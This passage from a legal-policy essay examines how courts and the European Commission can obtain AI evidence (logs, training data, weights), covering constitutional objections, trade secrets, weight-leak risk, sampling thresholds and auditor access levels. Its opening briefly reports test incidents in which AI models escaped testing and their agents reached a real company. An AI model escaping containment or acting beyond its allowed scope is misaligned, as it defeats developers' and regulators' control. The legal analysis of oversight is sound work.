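OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defense under the AI Act, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and the summer's incidents happened during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels quoted by Soares, describes the Act as product legislation built around placing things on the market, and says that using it against unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions."

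The Commission replies that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model," beginning with its main training run. Stanciuc's account suggests a related theory, that the incidents could reveal a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission's position is strongest where a developer already sells the model that escaped, or releases it later, because the test then shows how well the company controls a product on the EU market. It is weaker for a model that is never released. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions," but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it may not include a test that unexpectedly reached a real company. If regulators had to wait for release before demanding access, they would see the most dangerous experiments only afterward.

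### Constitutional objections

American companies can object that a demand is an unreasonable search. This objection rarely works for a company's own records, but it may work better for its users' conversations. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history, even though the phone company holds the data. Chat logs can reveal at least as much about a person. Courts haven't settled how far *Carpenter* protects chat logs, so an agency would be safer asking for a sample with users' identities removed, like the one OpenAI had to give the newspapers.

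Routine bulk demands face a similar problem. New York City required home-rental platforms to hand over host data every month. In 2019 a federal judge blocked the rule, finding that it was probably an unreasonable search because the city wanted everyone's records without a particular reason. A state would invite the same challenge if it demanded a monthly copy of every chatbot conversation, but not if it requested one model's test results.

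The First Amendment protects companies against officials who use investigations to punish speech. In 2025 courts blocked separate demands by the Texas attorney general and the FTC for records of Media Matters, a group that had criticized the social network X, judging that they were probably retaliation. The usual three-part test might not have stopped either demand, since an official with a bad motive can still ask for relevant records.

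AI developers face the same kind of pressure. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. That demand was a response to an opinion an official disliked, while California's inquiry into xAI was a response to images that may have broken the law. A low threshold lets officials begin either kind of inquiry easily. Requiring them to state the suspected violation in writing would help judges tell the two apart and add little work for honest investigators.

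Companies also argue that disclosure laws force them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. This objection is serious against laws that make developers publish opinions on controversial subjects, but much weaker against a confidential demand for existing test results, which the company doesn't have to endorse.

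EU law also limits what the Commission can demand. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the EU's highest court annulled a demand for information in a cartel investigation because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. The AI Act also requires the Commission to state its purpose, so a vague request could fail in the same way. Under *Orkem* (1989), the Commission can make a company in a competition case produce documents and facts but cannot make it admit a violation. If courts apply this rule to the AI Act, the Commission could make OpenAI say which systems its agents reached, but not that its safeguards were inadequate.

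### Trade secrets and security

Trade secrets count as property under the US Constitution, so a government that destroys one by publishing it may owe compensation. The Supreme Court recognized this in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data. In 2002 an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists. Both cases concerned disclosure outside the agency. A regulator that reads a developer's training recipe and keeps it confidential does not destroy the recipe's value, so trade secrecy is a much better argument against publication than against inspection.

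Regulation 2026/1755 forbids the Commission to disclose business secrets, with some exceptions. For example, if its file on one developer contains another company's secrets, the Commission can show them to named outside lawyers and experts but not to the developer's own staff. These protections answer most of the companies' objection, but they also limit what other people can learn. An author or a rejected applicant whose complaint led to an evaluation might learn only that the Commission had closed the case.

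The most serious objection to handing over model weights is that they could be stolen. A foreign intelligence service could break into a regulator's computers even if the regulator has promised confidentiality, and every additional copy gives thieves another target. The AI Act requires officials to request only data that is strictly necessary and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures. Those duties are sensible, but neither the Act nor the regulation sets a specific security standard for weights.

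Evaluators could often avoid the problem by working on the developer's own computers, where they can run and modify the model without taking a copy away. The regulation allows this, since it lists access to the developer's hosting infrastructure and internal systems alongside access to the weights. Some risk would remain, because an evaluator could be careless or dishonest, but so could the employees who already have such access.

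The Commission also needs people who can use what it obtains. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect. They supervise companies whose AI agents can attack in groups of several hundred. Outside experts can help, but if a small team demands the weights of several models at once, it may create a security risk without learning much from any of them.

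## How to match the required evidence to the access requested

The European Commission can demand a model's weights without evidence of a violation, while a rejected job applicant needs a plausible complaint before she can see a spreadsheet. Neither threshold depends much on the harm disclosure could do. A simple rule would grant access when the probability of finding a violation, multiplied by the value of finding it, exceeds that harm. The required probability is then the harm divided by the value of finding a violation.

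The burden of disclosure includes the expense of the search, exposed trade secrets, users' lost privacy and the risk of a leak. The benefit of finding a violation includes compensation for people already harmed and the prevention of further harm. Suppose that benefit is 100 and the burden of disclosing a set of emails, measured in the same units, is 2. The judge would require a probability of a violation above 2% before ordering their disclosure. For a dataset with a burden of 30, the judge would require more than 30%. If the burden exceeds 100, the judge should refuse disclosure even if the violation is certain.

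### Why no single percentage works

In most US civil trials, the plaintiff wins if the claim is more likely true than not. In *Burden of Proof*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2012) questions this 50% standard by comparing courts with doctors. A sensible doctor weighs how much an operation would help a sick patient against how much it would hurt a healthy one, rather than operating whenever the chance of disease is above 50%. Kaplow adds that high stakes alone don't justify a strict standard, because they can make both kinds of error worse.

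Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, applies similar reasoning to motions to dismiss. The Supreme Court denied that plausibility is a probability requirement, yet it demanded "more than a sheer possibility" of wrongdoing. Kaplow suggests that the standard makes more sense if it combines probability with consequences. A 10% chance of catching the flu can justify a vaccination, but nobody would skip a best friend's wedding because of a 10% chance that it had been canceled. He doesn't claim that this is the only reading of the cases. If it is right, judges can already demand stronger facts when the search would be more expensive.

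### What the simple rule leaves out

The formula covers one request at a time, but companies also change their behavior when they expect courts to order access to their files. One developer might avoid using a pirated archive because it expects a search of its data, but another might cancel a lawful and useful hiring tool to avoid years of discovery. Kaplow would let a case continue only if the gain from deterring harmful acts exceeds the loss from discouraging harmless ones plus the cost of continuing the case.

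Judges can't measure these effects from the filings in front of them. In Kaplow's example, letting more cases continue raises the expected cost of committing a harmful act from 50 to 60. This increase deters only people who would gain between 50 and 60, so the benefit depends on how many such people there are. It also depends on what judges do in other cases, because those decisions determine whether the expected cost starts at 50 or at 10.

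In Kaplow's analysis, expensive litigation is a reason to end a case early, but it also makes deterrence more valuable, because every prevented violation avoids a possible lawsuit. Kaplow also finds that evidence held only by the defendant favors continuing a case if violations of that kind are usually hidden, but tends to favor ending the case if most such violations leave evidence outside the company. This distinction helps people who suspect that hiring software is biased, since applicants can rarely see how a tool treated anyone else.

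A stricter standard can even increase the number of innocent people courts find liable. If it weakens deterrence, more violations occur, and investigators open more cases and have more chances to accuse the wrong person. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, also finds that the best rule for an early stage is a different kind of rule from the best one for final liability. A court therefore can't set an access threshold by slightly lowering the trial standard.

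The simple formula is still a useful starting point because a judge can roughly estimate its three quantities. Legislators and rule-makers are better placed than judges to account for deterrence because their rules cover many cases at once.

### Taking a sample first

Suppose a violation is worth 100 to find, full access costs 30, and the evidence so far puts the probability at 18%. Full access would gain 18 on average and cost 30, for a loss of 12, so the judge should refuse it. But suppose a sample of output logs costs only 2, flags 80% of real violations and wrongly flags 10% of innocent developers. In 1,000 such disputes, the results would be:

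| | Violation | No violation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample flags a problem | 144 | 82 | 226 |
| Sample flags nothing | 36 | 738 | 774 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

A flag raises the probability of a violation to about 64% (144 out of 226), well above the 30% needed for full access. Without a flag, the probability falls to about 5%, and the judge should stop. The samples cost 2,000 in total, full access in the 226 flagged disputes costs 6,780, and the 144 violations found are worth 14,400. The net gain is 5,620, or about 5.6 per dispute, but 36 developers who broke the law go undetected.

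With these numbers, sampling is worthwhile once the probability of a violation exceeds about 8.5%. Above about 61%, the judge should skip the sample and order full access, because the sample would miss too many violations. A requester with an 18% case therefore has more than enough evidence for a sample but too little for full access. The 8.5% threshold is higher than the 2% obtained by dividing the sample's cost by the value, because a sample misses some violations and leads to some pointless searches.

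The sample also has to be accurate. If it wrongly flagged 40% of innocent developers, its likelihood ratio would fall from 8 to 2, and sampling first would lose about 1.8 per dispute.

Kaplow recommends starting with whatever step yields the most information for its cost, and dividing a case by type of evidence rather than by legal issue. In a malpractice suit over a failed operation, the first step might be to review the patient's records and interview a few people who were in the operating room, leaving the rest of the hospital's files for later. But splitting a search adds expense. If two parts cost 10 together but 6 each when done separately, stopping after the first part saves only 4.

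US courts have sampled evidence in this way before. Cen and colleagues describe *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a job discrimination suit in which relevant emails were on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court used a sample to estimate how useful the tapes would be as evidence. It then allowed the restoration but made the employee pay part of the cost.

### The three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a test for disputes over AI evidence. The judge first compares the two sides' access to models, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The request fails if the requester can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has.

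The judge then identifies the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. For a claim about biased hiring software, this might mean being able to query the tool and see the employer's instructions to it and a sample of applications. The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk to the developer and does the same for the minimum access. The test favors the request if its ratio is at least as high as the minimum's.

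Finally, the developer can offer another way for the requester to prove the same thing without lowering the ratio. It can even accept an adverse inference, which lets the court assume that the withheld evidence would have hurt the developer's case.

The test's most useful idea is that one kind of access can substitute for another. Suppose a publisher has model outputs that match its articles, and the developer says the model was only predicting ordinary news prose. The publisher could query similar models from before and after an article appeared. If only the later ones can reproduce it, ordinary prediction is a poor explanation. A developer that has retired its older models could instead search the training data for the article's web address or phrases. A substitute that costs more than the original request may still suit both sides if it protects a more sensitive secret.

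Comparing ratios is a much weaker test. Cen and colleagues define the benefit as what the requester would have to spend to obtain equivalent access, so an expensive item counts as beneficial even if it proves little. Suppose the publisher would have to spend $100,000 to buy enough queries, and providing them would expose the developer to an expected loss of $10,000. The ratio of benefit to risk is 10. Training a comparable model would cost $50 million, and handing over the weights would create a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, or an expected loss of $5 million. That ratio is also 10, so the request for weights passes. Cen and colleagues expect such a request to fail, but their definition doesn't ensure that it does.

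The test leaves out the requester's chance of proving the claim, on the ground that nobody can know it in advance. But the first part of the test already requires the judge to predict whether access would let the requester prove the claim, so a rough estimate must be possible. Without one, a requester with only a hunch does as well as one with strong evidence.

Comparing ratios of benefit to risk can also block good requests when the minimum is very safe. If the minimum has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 0.1, its ratio is 100. A log sample with a benefit of 60 and a risk of 2 would fail because its ratio is only 30, even though its benefit exceeds its risk by 58, compared with 9.9 for the minimum.

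Another problem is that the risk covers only the developer's losses. It leaves out users whose conversations become evidence and people whom a stolen model could harm. Courts can't measure most of these quantities precisely under any test, but a judge using the simple formula would at least be estimating the right ones.

### A graduated scheme

The scheme in the table is a new proposal, not a summary of existing law. It keeps the first and last parts of Cen and colleagues' test and replaces the comparison of ratios with the threshold formula.

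| What opens | What the requester must show | Who decides | Safeguards | If the developer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents and evaluation records | Specific facts suggesting a violation, and the test or decision at issue | Magistrate judge or agency staff | Confidentiality terms; redaction of dangerous instructions | The court may infer that the records are unfavorable |
| A sample of output logs | A reason to expect the behavior in ordinary use | Magistrate judge, with a statistician's advice | Removal of identifying details; a question and sample size set in advance | The developer can't argue that the behavior is rare |
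| A search of training data | Evidence pointing to particular works or datasets | Magistrate judge | A neutral expert searches on the developer's computers and reports only matches | The court presumes that the developer used the works |
| Supervised testing of the model | A repeatable failure, or log results that ordinary prompts can't explain | Judge or senior official, after hearing both sides | A secure room; test prompts that the developer can't see; an access log held by a third party | The court treats the requester's own tests as representative |
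| Source code or weights | Strong evidence of a violation, and a reason why no safer step can settle the question | District judge or agency head, in a written decision | Inspection on the developer's premises, without copying; a prior security review | A presumption on the disputed point, plus daily fines |

The later items require more evidence because disclosing them usually involves more burden or risk. A requester should start with the least burdensome and risky item that could answer the question, even if it isn't in the first row. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a developer copied her books could go directly to a data search. Burden and risk also vary within a row. Letting an expert read the code of one content filter is much safer than giving access to a model's weights, so it may require less evidence than the table suggests.

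Suppose three families have transcripts in which a chatbot encouraged their teenagers to harm themselves. The transcripts would justify a request for the company's self-harm tests of that version of the chatbot. If those tests covered only short conversations, the families could ask for a sample of long conversations with users under 18. If the sample showed that the safety filter often failed late in a conversation, an expert could test the system with the filter on and off. The families probably wouldn't need the model's weights, because their claim concerns what the chatbot did.

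The first three steps could take place before a judge rules on a motion to dismiss if the federal courts adopted Rule 12(k), the limited early discovery proposed in *Codifying Plausibility Discovery*. A regulator would use the same steps, but for the first three it would state its purpose in writing instead of showing evidence of a violation. For the last two, it would also have to explain why the safer steps were not enough. That would be stricter than EU law, which requires the access to suit the evaluation but doesn't make access to the weights a last resort.

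The consequences of refusal apply only to the disputed point. If a developer refuses a data search, the court presumes copying, but the developer can still argue fair use. A presumption may be too weak when the withheld records would also help hundreds of other claimants, so the last row adds fines.

### Access frameworks for auditors

Outside auditors usually test AI models with the developer's consent and without suspecting a violation. Recent frameworks therefore tie deeper access to the model's risk or the confidence the auditor needs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses two frameworks from 2025. The AEF-1 standard requires "sufficient technical access" for whatever the auditor is evaluating, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access. Neither specifies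 when an auditor needs which kind of access.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels (AAL), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Its cost figures are very rough estimates.

| Level | Access to the model | Other information | Suggested use, or duration and cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
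| AL2 | Some internal signals, and fine-tuning on the auditor's data | Substantial | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | All internal signals, and custom training methods | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |
| AAL-1 | Prompts and outputs for several versions | A few internal documents and the company's own statements | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
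| AAL-2 | Some internal signals | Extensive documents and staff interviews | Months; about $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Full access to every model | Any system, process or decision | Years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Full access, with checks on the hardware | Several independent teams and surprise inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls its first level achievable now, its third very difficult and its fourth infeasible today. It recommends the first as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

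The same label can mean different things in the two frameworks. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes a model's raw scores for possible next tokens in black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues place them at a deeper level of access. A court order should therefore list exactly what an expert may see and change.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also specifies what each level of audit would miss, which could help a judge choose between them. An audit at the first level relies heavily on the company's statements and can't detect deliberate concealment. Such an audit may be enough to learn whether a chatbot gives a certain kind of answer. If there is good evidence that a company hid test results, the judge needs to order a deeper audit.

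Under the same framework, auditors should examine the whole company, because its best-known product may be safer than its internal models. That scope suits a regulator, but most private lawsuits concern one system, so a search of the whole company would go far beyond the claim. In those lawsuits, an expert should test the system with the settings in use when the harm occurred, because a new tool, filter or instruction can change how it behaves even if the model stays the same.

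The frameworks are most useful for their security methods. Charnock and colleagues explain that a developer can let auditors examine internal signals through a controlled interface, so the weights never leave its servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests monitored devices and "clean teams," whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. More advanced tools let both sides keep their secrets during a test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but as of January 2026 only on small systems not in commercial use. Judges shouldn't yet assume that such tools will work for a large model.

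Auditors also need time. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could find obvious problems in that time but would have struggled to design new tests. A judge who orders supervised testing should normally allow at least 20 business days.

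### Fishing, leaks and delay

The scheme would not prevent fishing expeditions if judges granted samples to anyone who asked. In the earlier example, a flag would raise a 2% chance of a violation to only about 14%, below the 30% needed for full access. The sample couldn't change the decision, so producing it would be a waste.

A requester could also keep asking for new samples until one flagged something. If each sample wrongly flags 10% of innocent developers, five independent samples would wrongly flag about 41% of them at least once. The judge should therefore make the requester state the question before seeing any logs, and should account for earlier samples when weighing a new result.

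A strict first threshold also discourages speculative requests, but Kaplow notes that it can be wasteful to make people spend heavily to establish facts the defendant could supply cheaply. Outsiders should not, for example, have to retrain a model to get a sample of a developer's logs.

Better security reduces the evidence a requester needs. Suppose inspecting a model's weights costs 30 before counting the risk of a leak, a leak would do 5,000 of damage, and finding a violation is worth 100. If a copy in an expert's office has a 1% chance of leaking, the expected damage is 50 and the total cost is 80, so the probability of a violation must be above 80% to justify access. If inspection on the developer's premises cuts the chance of a leak to 0.1%, the total cost falls to 35 and the required probability to 35%. If a leak would do 10,000 of damage, the total cost of providing the copy would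 be 130, and no amount of evidence could justify it because finding a violation is worth only 100.

These risks add up across cases. Twenty separate inspections, each with a 0.1% chance of a leak, have about a 2% chance of causing at least one. When several plaintiffs need the same answer, one expert should inspect the model for all of them. Supervised testing carries some risk too. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who sees token probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's design.

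A leaked model could harm people who have no part in the lawsuit, and neither side has much reason to speak for them. The judge should therefore hear from an independent security expert before allowing access to the model's weights.

Delay is a harder problem for a scheme with several steps. In the sampling example, the gain disappears if waiting for the sample destroys about 39% of the value of finding the violation. That could happen if the company retires the model or the harm continues in the meantime. A judge should order the developer to preserve the relevant model version and logs at the start, set a deadline for each step, and let a plaintiff with a strong case skip steps. The European Commission can set a deadline and a minimum speed for access to a model, which prevents a developer from slowing the evaluators. It can also choose experts from a standing list without a new selection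 process.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends independent mediation to settle access disputes quickly. Each extra step still needs supervision. Kaplow observes that many continental European courts manage cases in stages but have far more judges per case. American magistrate judges might struggle to supervise five steps in every AI lawsuit, which is another reason to use only the steps that could change the outcome.

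### Developers that stop testing

A developer may run fewer safety tests, or have its lawyers direct them, if courts can easily obtain the results. Under the scheme, failing to run a test that a careful company would have run would justify supervised testing at the developer's expense. The developer would save nothing by skipping the test, and an outsider would choose the questions. Attorney-client privilege would be less of an obstacle because it doesn't cover how a product behaves.

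A new test can show what a model does, but not what the company knew two years ago, so it would be little help with a claim about knowledge or intent. Judges would also need a standard for what a careful company tests. Published frameworks could provide one for the most powerful models, but they deal mainly with dangerous capabilities and offer less guidance on bias in hiring software.

Courts could also reward developers that look for problems. For example, if a company's own test found a fault and the company promptly fixed it, a judge could bar plaintiffs from using the test to prove carelessness but still let them use it to show that the fault had harmed them. This would weaken some injured people's cases. Companies would also exaggerate their repairs, so the protection should apply only if an independent test confirms that the repair worked.

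### Finding the requests nobody made

A count of granted and refused requests would leave out people who never asked. The same selection effect weakened the studies of dismissal rates. Lawyers and legal aid groups could record the inquiries they turn away for lack of evidence, including the type of system and the missing record. Regulators could publish the number of complaints that never led to a demand for records. These figures would show where people give up, but not whether their suspicions were right.

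A neutral expert could examine a random sample of refused requests to estimate how many were sound. If 10 of 200 were sound, the rate among all refused requests would be about 5%, and probably between 3% and 9%. Under a 30% threshold, that would suggest judges were refusing the right requests. If 80 of the 200, or 40%, were sound, judges would be refusing too many. Legislators would have to authorize such reviews, and developers would probably accept them only if the results stayed confidential.

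Reviews of refused requests still miss people who never contacted a lawyer or regulator. Auditors could estimate how many violations go unreported by checking randomly chosen products, whether or not anyone has complained about them. They would have to look deeply enough to detect hidden violations.

The best evidence of deterrence would come from an experiment in which a court system randomly chose half of its districts to allow early log samples for two years, then compared new filings between the two halves. The comparison should separate claims that depend on the developer's records from claims that outsiders can support themselves, since early samples should mainly affect claims that depend on the records. If more of those claims were filed in the districts that allowed samples, and the samples often confirmed the suspicions, the old rule had been keeping sound claims out of court. If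 most of the additional samples did not support the suspicions, the new threshold would be too low.
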